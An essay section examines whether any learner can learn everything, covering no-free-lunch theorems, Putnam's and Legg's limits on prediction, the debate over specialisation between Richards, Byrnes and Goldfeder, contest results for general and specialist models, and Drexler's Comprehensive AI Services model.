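A standard based on human conception should leave these tasks out because no one could use them to tell a general machine from a narrow one. It also shouldn't let exotic abilities make up for missing ordinary ones. A machine that understood something humans never could, but couldn't learn to read a map or follow a recipe, would be a remarkable specialist. Bats echolocate far better than any human, but nobody takes that as a sign that bats are generally intelligent.

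## Can any learner learn everything?

If general intelligence covers everything computable, it includes tasks that no human could set or judge, along with many that humans do every day. No finite machine could store a ready-made skill for each of them, so people who defend this scope, as Hassabis did against LeCun, usually mean that a general system could *learn* any of them. Since the 1960s, mathematicians and computer scientists have proved several theorems about whether a learner could do that. Some show that no learner can, while others show that a very simple learner can come close, given enough time.

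### The no free lunch theorem

David Wolpert published the best-known of these results in 1996. He proved that if all possible problems count equally, every learning method does equally well, on average, on cases outside its training data. Computer scientists call this a "no free lunch" theorem because a method can beat the average on some problems only by doing worse on others.

Suppose an island has three kinds of berry, A, B and C, and each is either edible or not. That makes eight possibilities. A castaway tries A and B and then has to guess about C. If A and B are both edible, two possibilities remain, one in which C is edible and one in which it isn't, so either guess is right in one and wrong in the other. The same holds for every other result for A and B. Each of the sixteen possible rules for guessing C from A and B, however unreasonable, is therefore right in exactly four of the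 eight possibilities.

Seeing more cases doesn't help a learner predict the ones it hasn't seen. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses the example of porridge that is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort the eight kinds into tasty and not tasty. Someone who has tried six of them still faces four possibilities for the other two. Any pair of guesses is entirely right in one of the four, half right in two, and entirely wrong in one.

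Engineers often choose between models by testing them on held-back data and keeping the one that does best. The theorem implies that keeping the one that does worst would work just as well on Wolpert's average.

In 1997, Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem about search, such as looking for the highest point in a landscape. Averaged over every possible landscape, all search methods that never check the same spot twice do equally well. Walking uphill works no better than wandering, because in most of those landscapes the height of one spot doesn't help predict the height of the next. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert points out that ignoring spots already checked in a search corresponds to ignoring cases already seen in learning.

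### What the average assumes

Some of the castaway's eight possibilities may be more likely than others. Suppose berries on this island tend to be alike, so that "all edible" and "none edible" have a probability of 1/4 each and the six mixed possibilities have 1/12 each. A sensible rule is to guess that C matches A and B when those two agree, and to guess "edible" when they don't.

| A | B | C | Guess for C | Result | Equal weights | Uneven weights |
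|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edible | Edible | Edible | Edible | Right | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Edible | Edible | Not | Edible | Wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Not | Not | Not | Not | Right | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Not | Not | Edible | Not | Wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Edible | Not | Edible | Edible | Right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Edible | Not | Not | Edible | Wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Not | Edible | Edible | Edible | Right | 1/8 | 1/12 |
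| Not | Edible | Not | Edible | Wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 |

With equal weights, the rule is right half the time, as Wolpert proved it must be. With the uneven weights, it is right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3. With the same uneven weights, a castaway who expected C to differ from A and B whenever those two agreed would be right only 1/3 of the time.

So whether one learning method is better than another depends on how likely the various problems are. Weighting them equally isn't neutral, because it assumes that A and B reveal nothing about C. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier critics who made this point about the theorem in general. If all possibilities are equally likely, nobody can learn anything from experience, so no learning method beats any other.

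Wolpert accepted that some methods do better than others in practice, because real problems aren't equally likely. He argued that nobody can justify this by reasoning alone, and that as many ways of weighting the problems favour one method as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this repeats the original assumption at the level of weightings, by treating them all as equally likely. They think Wolpert has to justify the equal weights and hasn't done so.

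They do accept a weaker claim that needs no weights. Every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. For example, if C is the odd one out, the castaway who expects berries to be alike goes wrong, but one who expected an odd one out would have been right.

This counts against the idea of a universal learner, but it doesn't refute Hassabis, who allowed the learner as much data as it needs. The castaway lacks data, and trying C would supply it.

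### For every predictor, a sequence it gets wrong

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam criticised Rudolf Carnap's attempt to set out formal rules for reasoning from experience. Putnam thought a computer should be able to carry out such rules, and that anyone following them should eventually notice any computable pattern. He proved that no set of rules can meet both conditions, however much data is available.

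His original proof was rather involved, but Sterkenburg (2026) gives a version in *Solomonoff Induction* that takes only a few lines. A predictor reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses each symbol before it arrives. Suppose it starts by guessing 0 and then always expects the last symbol to repeat. An opponent can defeat it by writing the opposite of each guess. The predictor guesses 0, so the opponent writes 1. It then guesses 1, so the opponent writes 0, and so on. The predictor gets every symbol wrong, even though the resulting sequence, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, has a pattern most children would spot.

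A programmer could improve the predictor by teaching it to recognise alternation. The opponent would then run the improved predictor and reverse each guess, producing another sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. This works against any predictor that a computer can run, and the resulting sequence is computable because a program can do the opponent's job. Turing's proof about the halting problem uses the same trick.

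Guessing at random hardly helps. The opponent can work out which symbol the predictor is less likely to guess and write that one, so the predictor is right no more than about half the time. These sequences can still be learned, because a second predictor could run the first, reverse its guesses and never make a mistake.

E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that what a learner can learn also depends on the kind of data it receives. He counted a learner as successful if its answers are always right from some point on, even if it never knows it has reached that point. Even by this lenient standard, there are simple problems that no learner, computable or not, can solve.

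For example, suppose a teacher has in mind either all the whole numbers from 1 upwards or only those from 1 up to some limit. She calls out numbers from the set, repeating them as often as she likes, as long as every member eventually comes up. She repeats "1" until the learner guesses that the set contains only 1, which it has to do at some point because that may be the truth. She then repeats "2" until the learner guesses that the set is 1 and 2, and so on. If the learner ever stops changing its guess, she keeps repeating the same number, and the learner is wrong about the set that ends there. If it keeps changing its guess forever, she calls out every whole number, and the learner never settles on the right answer.

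The learner's task would be easy if the teacher also named numbers that aren't in the set. The learner could guess "all of them" until it heard that, say, 8 was excluded, and then lower its estimate of the limit whenever she excluded a smaller number. Gold was interested in languages, where the corresponding question is whether someone who hears only correct sentences can work out the grammar. "Given enough data" is therefore too vague, because even an endless supply of data may not be enough if it is the wrong kind.

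Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a predictor could at least learn all the *simple* sequences. He measured a sequence's complexity by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it. He showed that for any level of complexity, some predictor can learn every sequence up to that level, but the predictor must be about as complex as the most complex of them.

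The reason is Putnam's trick. Suppose a predictor is 1,000 bits long. A program containing a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its guesses can generate a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, and this program is barely longer than 1,000 bits. A predictor that could learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits would therefore need to be about a million bits long. Legg concluded that no elegant, computable theory of prediction can be very general.

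His result is consistent with simple predictors learning some complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will eventually succeed on a sequence that begins with a billion random digits and continues with nothing but 0s. But it will fail on many far simpler sequences.

Legg also proved that, above a certain level of complexity, mathematicians can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even if it does. He estimated this level at around 1,000 bits, about as much information as 125 characters of ordinary text. So he expected that people building very general learners would eventually have to rely mainly on experiment.

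### Learning by majority vote

A learner that starts with a list of candidate rules can do surprisingly well. Suppose it has a million rules for predicting whether it will rain tomorrow, and one of them is always right. Each day, the learner makes the prediction that most of the remaining rules give. Once it sees the weather, it drops every rule that was wrong.

Whenever the majority is wrong, the learner removes at least half of the remaining rules from its list. At most 500,000 rules are left after one mistake, and at most 250,000 after two. After 19 mistakes, at most one rule is left, because a million divided by 2¹⁹ (524,288) is less than two. That must be the rule that is always right, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however long it forecasts the weather.

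The rules can start with unequal votes. If the correct rule starts with a quarter of the total vote, the learner makes at most two mistakes. If it starts with 1/1,024, the learner makes at most ten, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Sterkenburg proves a more general version in which the rules give probabilities and none of them has to be perfect. The learner never does much worse than the best rule on its list, and the gap depends on that rule's initial share of the vote.

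The initial votes are the learner's inductive bias. They have to add up to 1, so the learner can favour some rules only by giving others less. But cutting a rule's initial vote to a thousandth of its size adds only about ten mistakes if that rule turns out to be correct, so a learner can strongly prefer simple explanations and still accept a complicated one fairly soon if the data require it.

The list could even include every program up to a certain length. There are 2¹⁰¹ − 1 programs of up to 100 bits, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. If one of them always predicts correctly, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes. The learner must drop any program that hasn't answered within a set time. Otherwise it might wait forever for a program that will never answer, and Turing proved that no general method can identify those programs in advance.

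This learner needs few examples, but it has to run about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs. A computer that ran a billion billion programs every second would take about 80,000 years to make its first prediction. 100 bits is also very short for a program, roughly enough to store a twelve-letter word.

The voting learner doesn't contradict Putnam. To defeat it, an opponent would have to run the whole vote before writing each symbol. That takes far longer than the time cap, so no program on the list could generate the opponent's sequence. Legg describes a predictor, itself a short program, that raises both the cap and the maximum program length as the sequence gets longer. It can eventually learn any sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, which includes every sequence that anyone is ever likely to compute.

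However, this predictor takes far longer to make a guess than its sequences take to generate. Legg notes that Putnam's trick also works when a sequence's complexity includes the time needed to generate it. If a learner has to answer within a second, there is a sequence it always gets wrong, and generating that sequence takes only a little more than a second per symbol.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed removing the cap. In one version of his theory, an ideal predictor combines the predictions of all possible programs, giving shorter programs more weight. It eventually predicts every computable sequence correctly, so no one has come closer to describing a universal learner. It is exempt from Putnam's argument only because no computer can run it.

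A computer can calculate better and better approximations to the ideal, but it eventually has to stop and make a prediction. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which Putnam's argument applies to. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) likewise argues that no computable approximation behaves like the ideal in the long run. The ideal predictions also depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another, and there is no agreed way to choose a language.

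### Running a program and finding one

These results let us test the claim that a Turing-complete system, one that can run any program given enough time and memory, can learn anything computable. Running a program is very different from finding it from examples. Suppose a lock opens for only one of the 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) strings of 40 bits. Any cheap computer can run the program that checks a string against the right answer, but someone who has to find that string by trying one per second could need about 35,000 years.

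Predicting what the lock will do is much easier than opening it. A learner that always predicts "it won't open" is right 1.1 trillion times for every mistake, but it still can't open the lock. Whether it has learned the task depends on whether it is scored on predicting the lock or opening it.

The claim that the brain can learn anything computable could mean several things. If it means that the brain can do this from examples, Putnam's argument refutes it, however much time, memory and data the brain has. The argument applies only to learners that a computer could simulate, and some philosophers deny that the human mind is one. Hassabis can't use that defence, because he describes the brain as an approximate Turing machine.

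The claim that a person can learn everything is much easier to defend if learning includes instruction, since a patient person with unlimited paper could follow any written program. But a laptop with enough storage could do the same, and following instructions doesn't explain how people invented chess.

He might instead mean that the brain, given enough time and memory, could learn anything that a computer could work out in a reasonable time. Putnam's argument doesn't rule this out, since Legg's short predictor can do it for sequences. But this is a poor test of general intelligence, because a program that tries every possibility in turn would pass, even though it would take billions of years to learn noughts and crosses. If such a program shouldn't count as generally intelligent, a definition based on learning has to take speed into account.

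There is also some doubt about whether today's AI models are Turing-complete. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that transformers, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, do a limited amount of computing for each input. A chatbot can compute for longer by writing out intermediate steps, but it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. External memory would loosen this limit, as a notebook does for a person, but the model would still have to work out which program to write down.

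### Do these theorems rule out AGI?

Goldfeder and colleagues use the no free lunch theorem to reject definitions of AGI that cover everything computable. Their conclusion is right if the machine must do every task well with limited resources, but the theorem is a weak reason for it. The theorem is about average performance over all possible problems, nearly all of which have no pattern to find. People who want to build AGI don't need it to solve problems like predicting coin tosses.

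Goldfeder and colleagues restate the point in terms of energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better at those. This argument differs from Wolpert's and assumes that the system has to prepare for every task separately. Someone who has learned to read doesn't need to learn again for each new book. A system that learns only when a task comes up also needs no energy for the infinitely many tasks that never do. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, though it can also do harm when they conflict. The strength of the energy argument therefore depends on how much real tasks have in common.

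Majumdar (2026) goes further in *The Relativity of AGI*, arguing that any claim about general learning assumes some distribution of tasks, meaning a list of tasks and how often each comes up. The same system could be general under one distribution but not another. He thinks the claim that a machine is AGI is undefined, rather than false, unless it specifies the tasks, the measure of success and the available resources.

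Majumdar is right that people should specify the tasks, but the proof that generality is relative shows less than it seems to. If a system does well at one task and badly at another, it will count as general under a distribution that contains only the first task, but not under one that contains only the second. Any skill is relative in this sense. A good driver in Norway might be a bad one in Delhi, but the term "good driver" is still meaningful. Many definitions of AGI also indicate their tasks at least roughly, as OpenAI's does with "economically valuable work".

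Majumdar's proof also doesn't support his claim that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop a system from being general. Suppose a general system may fail at most 5 per cent of its tasks. The proof shows that if there is any task the system can't do, replacing more than 5 per cent of the tasks with that one will disqualify it. But if we replaced only 2 per cent of the tasks this way, a system that had failed 1 per cent would still qualify, since its failure rate would rise to only about 3 per cent.

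Majumdar's last argument is that no program could correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which is related to Turing's result about halting, and infers that a machine can't reliably certify that it or its successors are generally intelligent. But Rice's theorem concerns programs that are free to run forever, whereas his own definition gives every system a fixed budget. If the list of tasks is finite and each has a deadline, an examiner could in principle run the system on all of them and count the failures, though this might take an impractical amount of computation.

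### Are real tasks alike?

Goldblum and colleagues reply most directly to people who use the no free lunch theorem in this way. They argue that real problems are very unlike the typical problem in Wolpert's average, because real data have structure, and much of that structure is shared across fields. They measure structure by how far a computer can compress the data. At most one random string in about 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, while ordinary datasets shrink a great deal.

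Goldblum and colleagues tested the idea on networks designed for photographs. They took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on adverts, and turned each entry into a pixel. The resulting images looked nothing like photographs, and neighbouring pixels had no special connection, but the networks still learned to make good predictions. The researchers attribute almost all of this success to the networks' preference for simple patterns.

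Language models have a similar preference. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, assigned much higher probability to sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which come from a short formula, than to sequences that needed a longer one. The preference was stronger in larger versions of the model. Untrained copies of GPT-2, an earlier model, also tended to produce repetitive sequences. This suggests that the preference comes partly from the network's design and not only from training on human writing.

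A defender of Wolpert could say that engineers still have to choose the right kind of model for each problem, and that the intelligence lies in their choice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that many standard learning methods work this way. A statistician might use the same method to fit a straight line to fuel consumption and a wave to the tides, but the statistician, not the method, decides which shape to try.

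Goldblum and colleagues reply that a machine could make the choice too. Suppose it tests 100 million models on 20,000 examples and keeps the one that does best. Luck may make that model look better than it is, but probably not by much. Goldblum and colleagues calculate a probability of more than 99 per cent that its error rate on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its rate in the test. The reason is much the same as for the voting learner, where doubling the number of candidates adds at most one mistake. Trying 100 million models would still take a huge amount of computing. The machine that chose between them would also have a bias of its own, so it wouldn't be a universal learner, though it could still be a very broad one.

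It is less clear that simplicity explains why this works. Researchers still use Solomonoff's theory to explain the success of neural networks, and Sterkenburg lists several attempts from 2024 and 2025. He is sceptical because the guaranteed success of Solomonoff's ideal predictor depends on giving every candidate *some* weight, not on giving simple ones more. What counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe the candidates. These doubts affect the explanation more than the experiments, in which the networks did learn from data they weren't designed for.

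Simple patterns can also be impossible to find in practice. Modern encryption often uses a key of 128 bits. Anyone who has the key can turn the scrambled message back into text with a short program, so the message has plenty of structure, but it looks random to everyone else. Trying every key would mean testing about 3 × 10³⁸ of them, more than the number of programs the voting learner had to run. Banks rely on no human or machine being able to learn to unscramble messages from examples.

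Photographs, speech and flight delays evidently aren't encrypted in this way, which is why the same kinds of network can learn about all of them. But Goldblum and colleagues tested datasets that people had chosen to collect, and people mostly collect data when they expect to find a pattern. Their results are good evidence that one learner could handle a wide range of tasks people care about, but much weaker evidence about tasks that nobody has thought of collecting data for.

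## Must a general system master every task itself?

Even if one learning method could work for nearly every task people care about, a single trained system might not be good at all of them. A university can train surgeons and pianists by much the same methods, but we don't expect one graduate to be both. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, argued in a 2022 podcast interview that machines will have to specialise too. Steven Byrnes (2022) quotes the argument at length in *Response to Blake Richards* and replies that a general system needn't have every skill as long as it can work out how to acquire the ones it lacks.

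### Placing bets

Richards starts from the no free lunch theorem but grants that it covers many tasks nobody cares about. He therefore asks whether one system could be good at everything people might *want* it to do, and says there is no mathematical proof about that. His intuition is that a system could be good at a remarkably wide range of things, perhaps wider than a human's range, but that its designers will have to choose which tasks to favor. He expects separate systems for science, robotics and conversation, rather than a single system that predicts how proteins fold, manages traffic, manufactures new materials and also chats about your grandmother's latest visit.

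Richards's evidence comes from the training of neural networks. A language model trained on text gets better at many related language tasks, but he had seen no convincing demonstration that the benefit extends to arbitrary tasks. He cited Gato, a single network that DeepMind trained in 2022 to play video games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. He interpreted the results as showing that training on related tasks still helped more than training on everything.

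This is fairly weak evidence. Gato had 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3. And even if related data help more than unrelated data, the unrelated data may do no harm.

The betting metaphor also assumes a fixed stake, so that money placed on one horse can't go on another. Humans are better than chimpanzees at managing traffic, making materials and holding conversations, and they didn't have to give up one of these abilities to get the others. A larger or better-designed system can improve at everything at once. Richards is right that a system of a given size faces trade-offs, but those trade-offs don't determine how wide a system's range can become.

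### Downloading AlphaFold

Byrnes thinks Richards is picturing a fancier version of GPT or AlphaFold, with only the skills its training gave it. But a system as general as a competent person would download AlphaFold if someone asked it to fold proteins and it didn't know how. If AlphaFold didn't exist, the system would start reading papers and textbooks and try to invent it.

Byrnes takes Richards's list and puts "building a system for" in front of each item. Folding proteins and directing traffic have almost nothing in common, but building a system for either one requires someone to understand an unfamiliar problem, work out what kind of machine would solve it, and get that machine built. Byrnes imagines giving the young John von Neumann, a mathematician who made major contributions to physics, economics and computing, thirty years for each problem, along with the relevant literature, a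 cluster of computers and money to hire people. He says that von Neumann could "maybe" build a good protein-folding system or a robot traffic guard. That is enough for Byrnes's argument, because Richards had said that no system would ever do all these things.

A machine could also add to its resources by running several copies of itself, with one learning chemistry while another learned finance, and by training a different AI for anything it was bad at, such as writing advertisements. It might also think faster, since Byrnes estimates that computer chips run ten million times faster than the brain. Even if engineers were 100,000 times worse than evolution at dividing work between parts, a machine would still think a hundred times faster than a person, so von Neumann's thirty years would take it less than four months.

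Thinking faster doesn't make everything else faster, though. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. Without those structures, an inventor would have had to run many experiments, however quickly it thought. Byrnes gives von Neumann computers, money and staff, so his example shows at most what a general mind could do with generous resources.

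Richards concedes much of this. In the same interview, he says he can imagine an AI that is very good at writing code and produces other AIs that are good at other things. But he considers the first AI a coding specialist, whereas Byrnes would say that a system able to produce whatever specialist it needs is what people mean by AGI. They also seem to disagree about how much the job requires beyond writing code. A machine that built a traffic-control system would also need to notice if the system was causing jams, find out why, and know whom to ask about roadworks. Byrnes thinks that a core set of abilities covers all this, and suggests asking successful start-up founders to list everything they have had to figure out. But founders who succeed in one industry often fail in another, so the core may be less general than he hopes.

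His reply also makes it harder to tell whether a skill belongs to the system or to the help it uses. Someone who needs Portuguese for a job but has no time to learn it could hire an interpreter. If hiring help always counts, a trivial program could pass by forwarding every request to human consultants and sending back their answers. Byrnes can exclude this program because he requires a general system to build new tools when the existing ones aren't good enough, and the program could do nothing if the consultants quit. A fair test of his kind of generality would therefore be to remove a ready-made tool and check whether the system could replace it.

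Downloading a tool also takes time. A surgeon who discovers an unexpected tumour mid-operation can't stop to learn how to remove it. For tasks like this, a machine must already have the skill, however good it is at acquiring new ones.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues also focus on acquiring skills, but they see this as a reason to drop the word "general". Their proposed goal for AI research, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. It doesn't have to have every skill at once, and they expect the best systems to specialise.

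Besides their argument from limited energy, they draw on ecology and economics. In ecology, a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them, so natural selection tends to favour specialists. They think markets work similarly, because customers will replace an AI that is too expensive or unreliable at their particular job with one that suits it better.

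Both comparisons support specialisation only under some conditions. Koalas do well as long as there are eucalyptus trees, but rats have spread over most of the world by eating almost anything. Customers also like having one product that does many things adequately. Smartphones have replaced most people's cameras, maps and torches, although a dedicated camera still takes better pictures. Unlike an animal, which can't swap its genes to suit a task, a computer can load one program for chemistry and another for cooking.

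Goldfeder and colleagues argue more directly from *negative transfer*, which happens when training on one task makes a system worse at another. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, *w*, which it gives as its answer to everything. The right answer is 1 on task A and 3 on task B. If training minimises the sum of the squared errors, (*w* − 1)² + (*w* − 3)², it sets *w* to 2, and the model is wrong by 1 on both tasks. Two separate models, one for each task, would get both right.

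But one model could get both right if it had a second adjustable number and an input identifying the task. And if the right answer were 1 on both tasks, practice on either would help with the other. So negative transfer depends on how much the tasks conflict and on the model's capacity. In robotics, for example, a collaboration called Open X-Embodiment pooled data from 22 kinds of robot in 2023. Laboratories with little data got much better results from a network trained on the pool. Where a laboratory already had plenty of data, training on the pool made a small network perform worse, but a much larger network made up most or all of the loss.

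Many large language models deal with conflict between tasks by *routing*, which means using only some of their internal parts for each piece of text. Goldfeder and colleagues regard this as specialisation inside an apparently general model. They predict that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry won't match a protein specialist at folding proteins unless it recovers specialisation internally, for example by routing. This exception makes the prediction hard to test, because if a general model did match the specialist, they could say that it must have specialised internally. By allowing the exception, they also concede most of what a defender of AGI would want, since one model could still do both tasks.

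Every SAI would be an AGI in Shanahan's sense, because a machine that could learn to *exceed* humans at any human task would meet his definition, which requires only a human's range of learning. The apprentice from the first section, however, is an AGI by his definition but not an SAI, because it never gets beyond an ordinary worker's level. Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is closest to François Chollet's, and that they differ from him by refusing to call it general and by rejecting human intelligence as the benchmark for progress. But "exceed humans" is also a human benchmark, and "any task humans can do" is a very wide scope. An SAI is specialised in what it does at a particular time, while its definition is about as general as any that uses learning.

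The proposed measure of learning speed needs to be defined in hours, examples or the cost of the computers, because the choice can reverse the result. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, overtook the leading chess program of the day after about four hours of training. Measured in hours, it learned far faster than any human. But its full nine-hour run used 44 million games, about 200 times as many as a person would play in sixty years at ten games a day.

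The undefined term "utility" causes a similar problem. Suppose one machine takes an hour to learn each household task and ten hours to learn each laboratory technique, while another machine's times are reversed. Which adapts faster overall depends on how much each kind of task matters. Goldfeder and colleagues say that their arguments are largely independent of the exact definition of utility. That may be true of their arguments for specialisation, but ranking these two machines requires a definition. Their complaint that OpenAI's definition can't be tested also applies to their own phrase "any task humans can do", since an examiner would have to try a machine on a great many tasks before concluding that it met that standard.

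### Generalists against specialists

Competitions give some of the clearest evidence about how much a system gains by specialising. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three of the company's models. The first, o1, was a general model trained to reason at length before answering. Engineers gave a copy of it extra training on programming problems and a hand-designed procedure for choosing among thousands of attempted solutions. They called this specialist o1-ioi, after the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The third, o3, was a later general model with no such hand-designed procedure for contests.

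| Model | Kind | Rating on Codeforces, a contest website | Score at IOI 2024, out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | General | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi | Specialist | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | Later general model | 2724 | 395.64 |

Specialising o1 produced o1-ioi, which had a Codeforces rating 541 points higher. The next general model, o3, was rated another 510 points higher, a gap at which the stronger contestant should win about nineteen times out of twenty. At the IOI, where each contestant could submit fifty solutions per problem, o1-ioi finished in the 49th percentile, while o3's score would have earned a gold medal. o3 also developed some of the techniques that engineers had designed for o1-ioi, without their help. For example, it would write a slow but simple program and use it to check the answers of a faster one.

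The comparison was unequal because OpenAI used far more computing power to train o3 than o1. It also tested o3 on the IOI problems after the contest, whereas o1-ioi competed live. The results show that a better general model can outperform an earlier specialist, but not how a specialist given the same extra computing power would have done.

Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA have since specialised the procedure around a newer model without changing the model itself. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to write many candidate programs. They then grouped and ranked the programs to decide which to submit, and achieved a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems.

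In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) also specialised their models. They trained a small model and a large one on a stronger general model's solutions to thousands of contest problems. The table gives the average result when each model had one attempt. ICPC is a contest for university teams.

| Model | IOI 2025, share of points | ICPC 2025, share of problems solved |
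|---|---|---|
| Small model, before specialising | 21.7% | 16.9% |
| Small model, specialised | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Large model, before specialising | 45.5% | 54.0% |
| Large model, specialised | 50.7% | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.2, a general model | 66.0% | 65.7% |

The specialised small model does about as well as the unspecialised large one while using 3 billion parameters at a time instead of 55 billion. This is a big saving for anyone who needs a model for only one job and will use it often enough to recover the cost of training. The large model had less to gain from specialising, and even afterwards it scored well below GLM-5.2.

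Ficek and colleagues then retrained the large model on solutions written by GLM-5.2 and ran it during the 2026 IOI, with the same time limits as the contestants and no internet access. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial, and the IOI didn't supervise it. The model used up to 760 powerful processors at once, so the resources weren't equal. On the 2025 problems, the specialist still had a lower single-attempt score than GLM-5.2, 59.4 per cent against 66.0. The researchers gave up a further 6.6 points by compressing it, because the compressed version ran 3.7 times as fast and could make more attempts. Their 2026 results cover only their model, so they don't show whether GLM-5.2 would have done better with the same processors and the same method of choosing between attempts.

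AI entries in mathematics contests have also shifted from specialist systems to general models. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialist systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. They scored 28 out of 42, one point below a gold medal. A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini read the new problems in ordinary English and scored 35, enough for gold, within the contest's time limit. Google had given it a little specialist help, including a selection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems. OpenAI also reported a score of 35 for a general reasoning model.

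Specialized chess programs are still far better at chess than general language models. In August 2025, the data-science website Kaggle held a chess tournament for general language models, and o3 won. Magnus Carlsen estimated its rating at about 1200, which is modest for a club player. The best chess programs are far stronger than Carlsen himself. Newer language models may play better than o3 did, but examining millions of positions a second is a great advantage in chess, and a small program can do this with much less computation than a model that also has to handle many other subjects. On Byrnes's view, this weakness matters little, because a language model with internet access could download Stockfish, a free program that beats every human. The weakness would matter in a tournament that banned outside help.

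Goldfeder and colleagues give AlphaFold as their main example of successful specialisation. In 2020 it took part in a blind test in which research groups predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, against 2.8 for the next best method. But the other methods were also built for proteins, so the result doesn't show how a broader system with the same data and effort would have done. AlphaFold's successor, AlphaFold 3, is broader and also covers DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It is more accurate at predicting how these attach to proteins than many earlier tools built specifically for that task.

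So specialising a given model usually makes it better or cheaper at the chosen task, but a specialist can still lose to a newer general model, and engineers often build the next specialist from a general one. Richards and Byrnes disagree about range, though, and contests are poor evidence about range, since each measures one kind of task that researchers chose because it is easy to score. Ficek and colleagues tested their specialists only on programming, so we don't know whether these models got worse at anything else. To test Richards's claim, researchers would have to give one system many varied tasks, including some its builders hadn't prepared it for, and time to learn or build what it needed.

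### Can a team of specialists be one general intelligence?

If specialists are cheaper, the world may end up with thousands of them and no single machine that does everything. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described such a world in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his model, called Comprehensive AI Services, AI systems provide services such as translation or engineering design, and one of these services is developing new ones. Suppose a court needs a translator for Faroese contracts. Some systems would interpret the request and gather documents, and others would build and test the translator. The finished translator would only translate and could not build anything.

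People learn and act with the same brain, but Drexler points out that AI developers can separate the two. A company can pool data from millions of miles of driving, use it to train a better driving system, and send the result to every car, so no individual car needs to be able to learn. He agrees with Goldfeder and colleagues that limits on time, information and resources rule out competence at everything, even for a system with an ideal learning method. But he thinks the services together amount to general intelligence. In slides from that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he wrote that the C in his model's initials "does the work of 'G' in AGI". In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), an EA Global talk on the same model, he explained that he avoided the term AGI because people take it to mean a single agent.

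The world has since come to look somewhat different, because a single language model can translate, write code and give recipes. Four years after *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler admitted that this technology had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, but he thought his abstract model still fitted quite well. The programming specialists support him on one point, since a general model wrote the solutions they learned from. But people designed the training and decided what to build, so they still did part of the work of developing new services.

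In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that general abilities may first appear in a group of systems with complementary skills. Under their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, the systems would have general abilities when they worked together, though no individual system would be an AGI.

Whether such a group counts as AGI depends on how its members are coordinated. Suppose there are a thousand specialist programs, each good at one job. A person might choose the right program each time, software might make the choice, or software might also build a new specialist when none of the thousand will do. Only the third arrangement can eventually handle a job outside the original thousand, so only it is general in the sense that Shanahan and Byrnes have in mind. The second might still meet OpenAI's definition, which refers to "systems" and doesn't say that one of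 them must do all the work.

Richards raised this possibility himself. He observed that human society is good at both art and science because it calls on different people for each, and wondered how far anyone would call that an AGI. Byrnes answered that he "absolutely 100%" would, if an AI could call on other AIs in the same way.

Counting the systems may not help much to answer the question anyway. The large model that Ficek and colleagues specialised has 550 billion parameters and uses a tenth of them for each piece of text, with the parts used varying from piece to piece. Its users would call it one model, although an engineer could describe it as a collection of parts with a mechanism that routes text between them. If those parts ran in separate buildings and gave the same answers, the model would be just as capable.

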